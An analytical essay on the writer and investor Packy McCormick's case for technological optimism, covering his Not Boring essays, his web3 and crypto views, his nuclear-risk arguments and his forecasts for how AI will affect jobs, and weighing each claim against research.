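# Packy McCormick's case for optimism and how he applies it to AI

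## Who Packy McCormick is and how optimism became his newsletter's mission

Packy McCormick is an American writer and investor. He publishes Not Boring, a newsletter on technology, companies and investment that he built up during the COVID-19 pandemic, and runs Not Boring Capital, a venture fund that invests in young companies, some of which he also writes about. In his essay *Optimism*, published in June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote down for the first time that Not Boring's mission is to make the world more optimistic. He argued that optimism about technology is better supported by the facts and more useful than pessimism. He has since applied that view to debates about artificial intelligence (AI), including how it will affect jobs, whether governments should regulate it early, and how seriously to take fears of catastrophe.

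### From office rentals to a newsletter

McCormick grew up in Philadelphia, finished college in 2009 and took a finance job at Merrill Lynch. He got bored and moved to Breather, a startup where he stayed for six years. According to the fintech company Mercury's *Packy McCormick, one man show* (2022), Breather began by giving people in Manhattan a place to nap and later went into workspaces.

McCormick described a serious flaw in Breather's business to the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy in February 2026, on The OSVerse's podcast episode *How Writing Shapes Companies*. Breather signed five-year leases, paid for construction, and then rented the rooms out by the hour. Its investors had also backed Uber, and they told Breather to add supply as fast as possible because that had worked for Uber, which did not sign leases. For a year Breather opened roughly one space a day, sometimes by putting a wall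 through a room so that the map would show two. Margins were minus 25%. Over a Christmas break, McCormick and a colleague, Ben Rollert, wrote a plan to switch weak rooms to monthly rentals, and for a while margins rose to plus 25%. He concluded that a clear piece of writing could change how people work. He left when he could see where the company was heading, and it collapsed during the pandemic.

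By then he had taken an online writing course, mostly to keep his mind active. The pandemic also ended his next plan, a members' club for people building things, so he asked his wife, who was pregnant, for three months to write. He had about 400 readers in March 2020 and earned nothing for nine months. The list reached 26,835 by the end of that year and 129,912 in June 2022. *Riding the Leopard* (McCormick, 2026) gives the figure for May 2026 as 265,556. The list grew faster before the essay on optimism than after it, increasing almost fivefold in the previous eighteen months and doubling in the next four years.

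### Who pays him

Not Boring was free until about the start of 2026, when McCormick added a paid section. For most of its life, it made money from advertisements and from long company profiles that the companies paid for, such as one on the corporate-card firm Ramp in December 2020. In 2021 he raised his first fund, of $8 million. He also became an adviser to a16z crypto, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm, and still held that post in August 2024, according to Every's *How Packy McCormick Finds His Next Big Idea* (2024). He has invested in the AI companies Scale AI and Replit, and O'Shea's *Packy McCormick, Not Boring* (2025) lists both among the investments his writing led him to.

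The roles overlap a good deal. Ramp paid for an article and is listed among the fund's companies, and McCormick (2025), in *My 5 Favorite Not Boring Essays of 2025*, counts another long piece on it among that year's work. He told Mercury that he only invests in companies he wants to write about. He is fairly open about this and even presents it as a strength. On the newsletter's description page, he bets that the most biased narrator, whose livelihood depends on an idea, is the most reliable.

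That is partly right. Someone who has staked a career on a battery company probably knows more about batteries than a columnist does and faces consequences for being wrong, but he also has the strongest reason to leave things out.

McCormick's financial interest hardly affects some of his arguments. It doesn't change the figures on world output, and he was optimistic before he had money at stake. In April 2020, when the newsletter earned nothing, he was already writing that mass layoffs at startups would be the best thing that could have happened to many of the people who lost their jobs. The interest matters much more to what he chooses to cover. He decides which companies readers hear about, and he says he would rather ask what the world looks like if a thing goes right than list the reasons it might fail. Readers have good reason to want a second source when a claim rests on his judgement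 of a company or technology he has invested in.

### The essays before June 2022

In *Optimism*, McCormick named nine earlier essays in which optimism had been an undercurrent. His view was not quite the same in all of them.

At the end of 2020, McCormick (2020) attributed his optimism to temperament. He wrote in *The Best Is Yet To Come* that he was "wired" that way and that his brain had a hard time picturing downsides. He also argued that investors get over-excited about a new technology, their money speeds up its development, and the technology outlives the bubble. He cited a 2018 paper that found a strong relationship between bubbles and innovation across two centuries. He drew from it the idea that wanting a product to exist helps bring it into existence, and he later applied this idea more widely. The share price of every public company he had praised that year had risen, but he called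 this luck as much as anything, since the Nasdaq had risen 86% from its March low.

By August 2021, McCormick wanted a framework, and in *Compounding Crazy* he borrowed from the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the blogger Tim Urban the claim that progress accelerates because each generation builds with the tools the last one made. He explained the acceleration through building blocks, such as software for payments or background checks that a startup can get from other firms. If a startup can plug these in, it needs ten people where it once needed a hundred, and the other ninety can start nine more companies, some of which make new building blocks.

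He then projected that world stock markets, worth about $117 trillion, would reach $320 trillion in a decade at their historical growth rate of 10.6% a year. He admitted that a spreadsheet can be made to show anything, and he listed what could go wrong, from interest rates to clumsy crypto regulation to unrest over inequality. He also conceded that accelerating progress does not guarantee that companies or markets capture the value. Because of that concession, a crash in prices would not refute him, but the soaring prices he cited at the start of the essay did not support him much either.

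McCormick's *Existential Optimism*, from that autumn, differs from his other essays on optimism. He had been rereading Jean-Paul Sartre, who held that people have no built-in purpose and define themselves through their choices. Sartre called this the most optimistic of doctrines because it leaves people's destiny in their own hands. McCormick thought power was passing from institutions to individuals through remote work, self-employment and web3 (internet services built on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies). People who gained that freedom would have nobody else to blame, and he worried that they had given little thought to how they would use it. He mentioned in passing that he was putting more and more of his net worth into web3. One reader commented that the independence was an illusion, since modern life still depends on giant organisations and nobody has a substitute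 for them.

In his last issue of the year, *The Best is Still Yet to Come*, McCormick (2021) called optimism "the financially dominant strategy" of at least the past two decades. Looking back at his forecasts from the previous December, he decided that his mistake had been too little optimism, because he had missed web3. His only prediction for 2022 was that it would make 2021 look normal.

### Web3, the crash and the debate

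McCormick had come to crypto late and a little bitter. He bought Bitcoin in 2013 and sold it a few months later, at a 50% gain, to go to Oktoberfest with his friends. He told the journalist Derek Thompson (2022), in *Crypto Crash, Part II*, that at Bitcoin's peak the sale was something like a $2 million mistake. He came back to crypto because he wondered what happens when a business model lets creators and users keep more of the value and the company in the middle keeps less. He apologised to his readers at the top of his first email about crypto, but before long he was writing about it every couple of weeks.

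In January 2022 the business professor Scott Galloway attacked web3, and McCormick replied in *The Web3 Debate*. He told readers that he was "very long crypto", meaning that he stood to gain if it rose. He defined web3 as an internet that its builders and users own, orchestrated with tokens, and he made some fair criticisms of Galloway's argument. Galloway had added the word "decentralized" to that definition and then attacked it. He had also claimed that 2% of accounts hold 95% of all Bitcoin, but that figure counts an exchange's wallet as one owner even though it holds coins for millions of customers. The corrected share was 71.5%.

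McCormick also granted that web3 had scams, frauds and bad actors, but he thought condemning it on those grounds was like condemning the internet because Facebook or 4chan exist. That analogy is weak because fraud on 4chan is peripheral to the internet, whereas tokens are central to web3 and are financial assets that can be stolen from the moment someone issues them.

Charlie Warzel of *The Atlantic* complained that posts like McCormick's left him feeling stupid because their breathless urgency did not match whatever they were describing. Pixel Envy's *The 'Hollow Abstraction' of Web3* quoted the passage with approval.

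The crypto market crashed in May 2022. According to a *New York Times* report from that week, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Crypto Crash*, the market lost more than $300 billion in days, Bitcoin fell to its lowest price since 2020, and a coin marketed as stable collapsed. Soon afterwards, McCormick went on Logan Bartlett's podcast opposite the entrepreneur Zach Weinberg, who asked him for one real use of crypto. It was eight in the evening, and McCormick had just wiped his son's vomit off his shirt. He mentioned mortgages on the blockchain, and Weinberg sharply criticized the answer. A clip of the exchange spread across Twitter while McCormick was sleeping on a hospital floor beside his son, who had a respiratory virus.

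### What he means by optimism

According to Mercury, *Optimism* came out about a week after the debacle, and the profile's author read it as a plea for some leeway when people make mistakes. McCormick considered the debate good criticism and said the essay was not about that. He said other things had prompted it, including a letter by the musician Nick Cave on cynicism and a column by Ezra Klein on whether to have children in a warming world. The debacle and these other prompts probably all played a part.

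McCormick begins the essay with his old line that he is wired for optimism, then withdraws it because it would make optimism and pessimism equally valid temperaments, and he now thinks pessimism is wrong.

McCormick takes his definition of optimism from the physicist David Deutsch, whose book *The Beginning of Infinity* contains a "principle of optimism": all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge. Deutsch argues that if the laws of physics permit something, only not knowing how can stop people from achieving it. A disease is a physical process in a physical body, so a cure must be possible for every disease. When people fail, then, it is because they lacked the right knowledge in time. Deutsch calls this a way of explaining failure, "not prophesying success".

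McCormick does prophesy a little, adding that the long arc of history bends towards progress and that each new problem is an opportunity for more of it. Deutsch's principle doesn't imply this. A person could accept the principle and still expect a terrible century if the necessary knowledge seemed likely to come too late. McCormick spends the rest of the essay arguing for what he added.

McCormick rejects both blind optimism and pessimism, but he wants to keep criticism. Blind optimism means acting as if one knew that the bad outcomes will not happen, and he calls it as useless as pessimism. Pessimism means expecting the worst or losing hope in the future, and he thinks it does harm because people who feel that way stop trying. Deutsch holds that progress comes only from conjecture and criticism, so an optimist who ignores objections loses one of the two sources of progress. Criticism and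 pessimism are harder to separate in practice, because the optimist has to decide whether a given objection is something to learn from or to push back against.

At the end of the essay, McCormick suggested a weekly roundup of hopeful stories. Readers liked the idea, so he tweeted a trial list on 1 July 2022 and promised a newsletter if it got more than 100 likes. A week later he sent subscribers *Weekly Dose of Optimism* (McCormick, 2022), which had ten items, including a poet turned Fields medallist, the Webb telescope and an interview with Demis Hassabis of the AI laboratory DeepMind. He ruled out cat videos and anything on why some stock or token was about to go up. The issue closed with a short list of things that were going badly. The following week he cut the roundup to five items in *Weekly Dose of Optimism #3* (McCormick, 2022). His brother Dan, then at a low point in his career,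 soon took it over and wrote it until *Weekly Dose of Optimism #165*.

### Bad actors

*Optimism* also discusses web3. McCormick agreed with someone on Twitter who had guessed that at least 95% of the projects would fail, and he acknowledged that there were a lot of scams. He was still optimistic because he expected the experiments to add knowledge and lead to good things that nobody had foreseen.

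He gave this estimate after the crash, so he gets no credit for it as a forecast. A 95% failure rate also isn't gloomy for a venture investor, because a fund can lose most of its bets and still do well if one pays off hugely. Someone with savings in a single token doesn't have that protection. The estimate also makes his view hard to test, because it allows for nineteen failures in twenty and he set no date for judging whether the twentieth was worth it.

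In July he told Thompson that "a ton of the hype" had been just about the money, though he thought people were now dismissing the technology too readily. Businesses then went bankrupt, and 2023 opened with Sam Bankman-Fried arriving at a federal court in New York (The Ringer, 2023). In *Compounding Crazy*, McCormick had listed the $18 billion valuation of FTX, the exchange Bankman-Fried founded, among the marvels of July 2021.

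McCormick returned to this episode in the February 2026 conversation with O'Shaughnessy. He said his optimism had led him to underestimate how reliably people will take a chance to do bad things, and that an open network full of money is about as good a chance as they will get. He is still fascinated by crypto, and noted that stablecoins (tokens pegged to an ordinary currency) are doing well. But he now says that his kind of optimism is "not a purely positive thing". He lost his confidence for a couple of years because of the episode, and thinks his readers lost confidence in him too, though he also calls it the greatest thing that could have happened to him.

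The admission is real but slightly odd, because he had known about the bad actors all along. In January 2022, he named them and dismissed them in the same paragraph. He underestimated how much they mattered, and a definition of optimism that leaves room for criticism did not prevent that mistake.

Fraud is also an awkward case for Deutsch's principle, because the fraudster knows exactly what he is doing. One can defend the principle by saying that everyone else lacked the knowledge to stop him, which is true. But then much depended on getting that knowledge in time, while the thieves were learning too.

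## Why he holds that optimism is more accurate and more useful than pessimism

When he launched his weekly roundup, McCormick summed up *Optimism*, his essay of 9 June 2022, in one sentence, saying that there is a lot to be optimistic about and that people need to be optimistic in order to progress. The first claim makes optimism accurate and the second makes it useful, though it could be useful without being accurate. Mollman (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg thinks pessimists ‘tend to be right’* that one of Zuckerberg's favourite sayings is that optimists tend to be successful and pessimists tend to be right. McCormick wants optimists to be right as well. He argues in the essay that people are gloomier than the facts warrant, that optimism shapes reality, and that its downside is limited while its upside is unlimited.

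### Whether people are too gloomy

McCormick starts with a 2021 Pew poll in which 68% of Americans thought their children would not be better off than they were, making the United States the sixth most pessimistic country surveyed. He contrasts this with figures from Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker's chart shows world output staying close to zero from 1 BC until roughly the eighteenth century, then climbing to nearly $110 trillion in 2015. American output per person fell after 2007 but had reached new highs by 2013. McCormick writes that it would be unprecedented for the next generation to end up worse off.

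This is good evidence that people are much richer than their ancestors, but weaker evidence that the parents in the poll are wrong. Output per head is an average that can rise while most of the gain goes to a minority, so a parent can accept the chart and still expect her own children to struggle. McCormick adds that Pinker found similar gains in health, safety, knowledge and happiness, which strengthens his case. He also quotes Barack Obama's remark that anyone who had to pick a moment to be born, without knowing their sex or country, would pick now. That's hard to dispute, but it is about the present, and the poll was about the future.

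Why, then, do people feel so bad? Pinker partly blames the news, which comes out daily and so favours sudden events. *The seven laws of declinism* gives a good example: about 130,000 people a day have escaped extreme poverty over the past 30 years, mostly by degrees, while a fire or an invading army can ruin a family overnight and make the evening bulletin. McCormick also borrows five reasons from the finance writer Morgan Housel for why pessimism sounds clever:

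- Optimists seem oblivious to risk.
- Bad news helps people excuse their own shortcomings.
- Pessimism calls for action, while optimism means staying the course.
- Optimism sounds like a sales pitch and pessimism sounds like help.
- Pessimists extend present trends and forget that markets adapt.

McCormick disagrees only about action. He thinks pessimists resign themselves to their fate, while optimists have to do something. Both men may be right, since a hopeful investor can just hold his shares, but a hopeful founder has to build the company.

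Still, explaining why people believe something doesn't show that they are wrong. Optimists also have their own reasons to fool themselves. In *Justifying Optimism* (2023), Housel later warned about one of them, the "appealing fiction", which is something uncertain that a person wants so badly that they take it for a fact. His example is a Frenchwoman over a hundred years old whose happiest day was the armistice of 1918, because she was sure there would be no more wars.

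Even if the record is as good as Pinker thinks, it only partly supports a forecast about a new kind of technology. Anyone who bet on the collapse of economic growth in the past two centuries would have lost, and that should count as some evidence for optimism. But if a technology had ended civilisation, nobody would be here to look at the record. Every generation that looks back will find that civilisation survived, whether the risks were tiny or the generation was lucky. We can therefore learn a lot about recessions from the record, but very little about rare events that would end civilisation.

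Jason Crawford, whose summary of Pinker's book McCormick recommends, defends optimism in a different way, without extrapolating trends. He argues that the hardest problems are those that no known solution can fix, so anyone who soberly sticks to proven technology will end up a pessimist. People who forecast oil shortages counted proven reserves and were wrong because of reserves and technologies that nobody had proven yet. Kerosene helped save the sperm whale, and a process for making fertiliser from air arrived in time to replace guano. An optimist therefore has to believe in breakthroughs that nobody can yet name. Crawford bases that belief on a view, partly from Deutsch, that people can explain anything and that their progress comes from effort more than luck.

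I think this is the best argument for McCormick's accuracy claim, but it applies to dangers too.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, called the atomic bomb a foolish project that would never go off. Leahy was relying on what was already known and proven. If sober people undercount future solutions because nobody can describe them yet, they probably undercount future dangers for the same reason, so an optimist needs a further argument that the solutions will arrive first.

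### Whether optimism shapes reality

McCormick takes the phrase "optimism shapes reality" from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company in which McCormick has invested. Wang's *Optimism shapes reality* contains a memo he sent his staff in 2019 about scopes, which are engineers' estimates of how long a job will take. He thinks the estimate affects how long the job takes. With no deadline and great urgency, as when a website is down, people finish as fast as they can and the times form a bell curve. Once a manager sets a deadline at the median, people gain little by finishing early, but finishing late is still embarrassing. The quick jobs then stretch until just before the deadline, and the average time rises.

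In a simplified example, a job takes 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 5 days. Everyone who would have finished before the deadline now takes until the deadline, and nobody else changes pace. A deadline of 20 days then raises the average to about 22 days. A very optimistic deadline of about 13.6 days, which only one job in ten would have met, raises it to only 20.2.

Work finishes almost two days sooner with the optimistic deadline than with the realistic one, but hurrying without a deadline is faster still. McCormick leaves out that Wang accepts this ranking. Wang calls optimism "another less good antidote" and says the only real one is to work fast regardless of the estimate.

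Wang's curves are illustrations, not based on Scale's projects. His data come from about nine million marathon finishing times, which cluster near round numbers such as three and a half or four hours. This shows that runners care about targets, but not that a runner who would naturally take four hours and ten minutes does better by aiming for three hours than for four.

McCormick's other example is the Moon landing. He doubts that Americans would have landed on 20 July 1969 without John F. Kennedy's speech of 12 September 1962. He may be right, but Kennedy also had a rival in the Soviet Union and a Congress willing to pay. McCormick concedes that nobody can prove such counterfactuals. He still thinks pessimism has done enormous harm, which people overlook because they can see the optimists' failures but not the things pessimism prevented. But people can also overlook the benefits of caution,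 because they can't see the disasters it prevented.

Thomas Zurbuchen, who used to run NASA's science programmes, grants in *Power and Danger of Optimism* that optimism plays a crucial role in space, but he names "excessive and blinding optimism" as the biggest challenge to delivering missions on budget and on time. Teams oversell the benefits and play down the difficulties because otherwise there would be no mission.

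Psychologists have tested parts of this. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take. In the best-known part, as Silicon Canals recounts it, 37 students expected to finish their theses in 33.9 days on average but took 55.5. Only about 30% finished by their predicted date.

Wang could answer that the students would have taken even longer if they had predicted 60 days. Buehler, Peetz and Griffin tested that kind of claim in four experiments in *Finishing on time* (2010). They led people to predict early or late completion by suggesting a starting point for their estimates, a technique called anchoring, and then recorded when people started or finished the work. The predictions affected finishing times for tasks done in one continuous session, but not for tasks that needed several. Writing a thesis, building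 a rocket and building a company all take many sessions.

This doesn't quite refute Wang, because a prediction in an experiment is different from a deadline that a chief executive enforces. But if tight deadlines work because they are enforced, a pessimist can set them too.

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested whether optimism also makes people perform better. They gave volunteers a short practice test, then told some, chosen at random, to expect a good result on the real test and others to expect a poor one. In the age-guessing test, for instance, they told one group to expect 70% and the other 30%. The first group then expected to score 66% and the second 44%. Other participants, who knew about the set-up, predicted the scores.

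| Test | Hopeful group | Discouraged group | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages, online | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Mathematics, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Mathematics, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |
| Finding Waldo in 12 pictures | 5.57 found | 5.29 found | 8.14 and 6.08 found |

None of the differences between the hopeful and discouraged groups' scores was statistically significant, but optimism did make people try for longer. In the Waldo test, 310 people searched crowded drawings for a hidden character and could give up whenever they liked. The hopeful group spent 15.0 minutes, about 21% longer than the discouraged group's 12.4. They found about 5% more Waldos, a gain that could easily be chance.

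McCormick's best reply would be that founding a company is very different from looking for Waldo. A founder who persists for another year can change the product, find a new customer or learn something, and one success can make up for a lot of wasted effort. The British Psychological Society, in its summary of the research, also noted that the results don't show that optimism is ineffective as a broad approach to life. So McCormick could be right about decades and whole societies, but these experiments support only the idea that optimism makes people persist, and give little evidence that it improves their results.

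Tenney and colleagues also found that people recommend more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making it. That seems sensible, since a patient deciding whether to have surgery needs to know the real odds, and hope may help him once he has decided. McCormick recommends optimism both to founders who are already building and to politicians and voters who are deciding what to build or allow, but his evidence that it is useful mostly concerns the founders.

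### Whether the downside is limited

For his last argument, McCormick asks readers to guess how many people radiation from nuclear power accidents has killed. His answer is 47, with 46 deaths from Chernobyl and one from Fukushima. He cites Our World in Data, a research site, which puts nuclear power's death rate from accidents and air pollution at 0.07 per terawatt-hour, and he says coal is 351 times as dangerous. He also cites an estimate that Germany's move away from nuclear power caused an extra 1,100 deaths a year because coal plants replaced the lost power. He concludes that repeating the old disasters would risk 47 lives, while abundant clean energy could save millions by making it affordable to desalinate seawater or pull carbon dioxide out of the air.

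The figure of 47 deaths is far too low a measure of the danger, and it doesn't fit the rate he quotes. At 0.07 deaths per terawatt-hour, nuclear power would reach 47 deaths after about 670 terawatt-hours, which France's reactors produce in roughly two years. The figure also leaves out the hundreds of people who died in the Fukushima evacuation, whom he mentions separately, and cancers that nobody can trace to a particular cause. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected that radiation from the accident could eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people, about 85 times his total.

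His comparison with coal still holds by a wide margin. Four thousand deaths is fewer than the extra German deaths he cites would total in four years, and Our World in Data now estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour for nuclear power and about 25 for coal. He is right that fear of nuclear power has led to deaths. The promised benefits are less certain because they depend on nuclear energy becoming cheap, and he acknowledges that its costs have risen, which he blames largely on regulation.

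The downside was still finite in this case, and for many other projects it is also small. X, the laboratory Google founded for ambitious inventions, abandons most of the hundreds of ideas it starts, according to its *Optimism as a Strategy*. While working on internet balloons, it developed laser links that later became the basis of a separate project on the ground. Being wrong does X little harm because it can stop, keep what it learned and try something else.

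McCormick takes the general rule from Deutsch, who wrote that the harm from any innovation "that does not destroy the growth of knowledge" is always finite and the good can be unlimited. McCormick quotes the sentence in full but drops the restriction from the heading that follows, and he never discusses what it might exclude. It would obviously exclude an innovation that caused human extinction, and it might exclude one that led to a permanent tyranny that forbade criticism.

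A made-up bet shows how much the restriction matters. Each round, a player stakes everything he has. With probability 0.99 he gains 50%, and with probability 0.01 he loses it all and can never play again. The expected multiple is 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485, so each round looks very favourable, but the chance of surviving 100 rounds is only about 37% (0.99^100). As the rounds continue, the average outcome keeps growing because a shrinking group of survivors holds enormous sums, while the chance of ruin approaches 100%.

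If the player bets only half his money each time, a loss leaves him with the other half, and his wealth typically grows by about 24% per round. A venture fund is in roughly that position, but humanity can't keep part of itself safe from a technology that could kill everyone.

An optimist can reasonably answer that the risk needn't stay at 1% per round. If people learn enough from each round to halve the risk in the next, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%. Refusing to play is also dangerous, because a society that stops learning remains exposed to diseases and asteroids it could have learned to stop. The disagreement is then about whether people learn to stay safe faster than they gain the power to do damage.

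Nielsen takes that question more seriously than McCormick does in the essay. He worked on AI from 2011 to 2015, then began to doubt that he should have. He expects that people will one day discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligence would speed up the discovery. He largely assumes this, and admits that whether people accept it seems to depend on their training. He suspects that economists doubt it because they have little sense of how much hidden potential the physical world has.

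He also takes the optimists' record seriously. Over the past four centuries, individuals have gained power while violence between them has fallen, and he credits institutions and shared norms that made people safer. But he thinks someone has to keep supplying that safety. The order of inventions matters, for example, because a working missile shield is worth much more if it arrives before the missiles. The only defence against some inventions might be not to develop them. So he wants "coceleration", in which people speed up work on both new capabilities and safety, including the kinds of safety that companies have no commercial reason to provide.

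Nielsen still calls this optimism. He believes that optimists make the future, and that wise ones tend to make good futures and foolish ones bad futures. He compares people who deny catastrophic risk to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as if nothing were wrong. McCormick would presumably agree and call that patient a blind optimist. Nielsen's position fits McCormick's definition of optimism quite well, but not his claim that the downside is limited.

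### The passage on AI

McCormick discusses AI late in the essay, in only a few sentences. He imagines combining energy, education, space and medicine with the "grandchildren" of DALL-E 2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's image and text generators of the time, and says the results boggle the mind. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who called ubiquitous AI the most optimistic force people can imagine. He then acknowledges that there are pessimistic views of all these technologies, and that even someone as future-minded as Elon Musk has warned about AI. He writes that many of the concerns are valid and need attention, but that pessimists underestimate people's ability to evolve and to meet new challenges with new solutions.

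He doesn't say which concerns he means, and his reply addresses some much better than others. People who lose work to a machine can retrain, and a government that passes a bad law can repeal it. But adaptation takes time and requires survivors, so it doesn't answer the fear that the first serious failure will be one from which no one can recover.

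## What he expects people to gain from cheap machine intelligence

In April 2023, McCormick published *Intelligence Superabundance* in Not Boring, his main answer to people who fear losing their work to AI. He worried that a popular technology podcast had left listeners thinking there was no point in learning to code or starting a company, and he told them not to quit yet. He expects people to work about as many hours as they do now but get much more done.

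He asks readers to think of AI as an increase in the total supply of intelligence instead of a rival to human intelligence. He quotes the computer scientist David Gelernter, who wrote in 2010 that human intelligence is the most valuable stuff in the cosmos and that people are always running short of it. If Gelernter is right, a lot of useful thinking never gets done because nobody has the time or money for it, and AI can do that thinking first.

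### Roads, coal and lawyers

McCormick begins with induced demand, in which adding capacity leads to more use. When Los Angeles adds a lane to a motorway, the road can soon be as jammed as before because people who had been staying at home start driving. The blogger Casey Handmer estimates that demand for road space there is about thirty times the capacity, so the city would have to build an absurd amount of road before the traffic cleared. McCormick admits that not everything works this way, since people wouldn't drink ten times as much soda if factories made ten times as much.

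He then turns to the Jevons paradox, the finding that using a resource more efficiently can raise its total consumption. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in *The Coal Question* in 1865 (McCormick has 1856). Better steam engines did the same work with less coal, which made steam power cheaper. People found many more uses for it and burned more coal than before. McCormick sees something similar in commuting. People seem to have spent about an hour a day on it since Neolithic times, and when transport got faster they moved further out.

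Lawyers are his test case. In an earlier piece he had imagined "LawBots" taking their jobs, but the investor Sam Lessin replied that cheap lawyers would just mean more lawsuits, and McCormick came to agree. In about five minutes he got ChatGPT to explain how to sue a neighbour for planting trees on his property and to draft the complaint. He wouldn't pay a lawyer for that, but he thinks a lot of people would file if it cost only the court fee. The neighbour might then hire a human lawyer to defend himself.

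Finally, McCormick expects demand to grow along with supply because people's standards keep rising. He borrows this idea from Jeff Bezos, who called customers "divinely discontent." McCormick expects readers to want better-researched writing and patients to want their own concierge doctor. He grants that AI will automate some jobs, but he wonders how many professions will grow because of it. He especially expects more demand for people who can work out what is worth doing.

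A full motorway and a flood of lawsuits make a weak case for abundance. McCormick recognises this, and says it would be a "tragic self-own" to use the new powers for suing each other. Still, these examples show that rising use is poor evidence of rising benefit. The two neighbours have created work for a lawyer, but they would probably have done better to talk to each other.

One commenter raised a different problem. He wrote that lawyers earn about $25 an hour checking documents for big cases, and that they keep that work because the rules require a human to do it. If he is right, regulation protects those jobs, whatever happens to demand.

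### Why more demand for intelligence may not mean more demand for people

Suppose people use 100 units of intellectual work, all done by humans, and AI then halves the price. If the elasticity of demand is 1.5, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.5%, use rises to 100 × 2^1.5, or about 283 units. McCormick is right so far, since use nearly triples.

But if AI does 80% of the 283 units, people do only about 57, down from 100. They keep as much work as before only if AI's share stays below about 65%. Their income could fall further than their work. Total spending rises from 100 to 141, but people would receive only about 28 of it if they earn the new, lower price for each unit.

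If instead every unit still needs a person and AI just lets that person work twice as fast, the 283 units take as much human time as 141 did before, so the demand for people rises by 41%. This case resembles Jevons's coal, because a better engine used less coal for each job but could not run without it. McCormick's conclusion follows if people are like the coal, but it may fail if they are more like the horses.

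Steam power kept horses in demand for a long time, because railways needed them to haul goods to and from the station. The number of horses in America peaked only in the 1910s. Trucks and tractors then replaced them because these machines could do the horse's whole job.

Even the favourable case depends on the elasticity. At 0.5, which is closer to the soda example, use rises only to 141 units, and the human time needed falls by 29% even though AI has replaced nobody outright. McCormick doesn't estimate the elasticity for law, medicine or software, and it probably differs between them.

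The best reply on his behalf is that a fixed list of tasks leaves out the tasks nobody has thought of yet. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 worked in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. If new tasks favour human skills, people can still be busy even if AI takes 80% of the old work. But *New Frontiers* also found that automation has eroded demand for labour faster since about 1980, with no matching rise in the technologies that add to that demand, so it supports the reply less for recent decades.

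In *We Automated Everything With AI and Tripled Our Headcount*, Shipper says he thinks AI makes yesterday's expertise cheap and creates more work for people in the process, and he offers his own company, Every, as an example. The case is real, but Every may not be typical, because it writes about AI and sells to people who are excited by it. A growing firm can also take its customers from others that are shrinking.

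The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a more careful version of the argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. But he expects future jobs to be radically different and to require a lot of adaptation. His broader framework, which treats AI as a normal technology, holds only until some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

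People who left farms could take factory jobs because a tractor can't learn to run a lathe. A system that learned new tasks as quickly as people do would take away that option. McCormick answers that AI lacks agency, the ability to have goals and act on them without being asked. He wrote in December 2025 that it "feels no closer" to having it.

### When fewer people need to work

In late February 2023, some weeks before he wrote about superabundance, McCormick started from nearly the opposite question in Not Boring's *The AppetiZIRP*, asking what people will do when the economy needs very few of them. The title puns on ZIRP, the zero-interest-rate policy that many people blamed for the silly jobs and investments of the previous decade. McCormick suggested that those jobs were an appetiser for that future. As it takes fewer people to meet everyone's basic needs, the rest have to find something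 else to do, and cheap money was one way to pay them for it.

His best statistic, from the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, is that farmers fell from 83% of American workers in 1800 to about 1% now. He also cites a chart showing that S&P 500 companies needed eight employees for every $1 million of revenue in 1985 and two in 2022. He wasn't sure whether the chart adjusted for inflation. Prices rose 2.78-fold over the period, so if it didn't, the real fall in 2022 dollars is from about 2.9 employees to two, or 30% rather than the chart's 75%. He warned repeatedly that his data were messy, that imports explain part of the decline in factory and farm work, and that he is not an economist.

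The farming figure is also a good counterexample to his later essay. Food became much cheaper to produce, but people didn't eat enough extra to keep the farmers employed, and most of the work disappeared. Their descendants found jobs elsewhere. Since 1980, by his count, America has added 18 million jobs in education and health and 15 million in professional and business services. So he can be right about the economy as a whole and still give bad advice to a particular lawyer or designer, whose trade may lose most of its jobs as farming did.

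McCormick then compares Kurt Vonnegut with Isaac Asimov. In Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano*, machines do the useful work, and most people must join the army or a corps that digs holes in the road and fills them in again. Asimov imagined that machines would take over the dull "subwork" and leave people free to study and do whatever they wished. McCormick sides with Asimov but thinks he underrated how much people like to compete. He expects jobs to become more like games with real stakes. In his Twitter poll, 81% of respondents said their job was already more game-like than "life or death". His followers are probably not typical workers, since few nurses or roofers read a newsletter on venture capital.

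The two essays are more compatible than they first seem, because in both he expects people to stay busy, though they differ on who pays. In the April essay, customers keep wanting more and pay the people whose work they need. In the February essay, he discusses a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which Sam Altman of OpenAI had just suggested testing on a large scale. A government or a very rich company would have to fund it.

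### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then tracked employment in each by age group, using monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them.

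This evidence is observational. Interest rates rose in 2022, and at about the same time technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The economists partly accounted for this by controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm, and the gap remained. The gap is roughly what one would expect if AI can do a junior's tasks but still needs an experienced person to check them.

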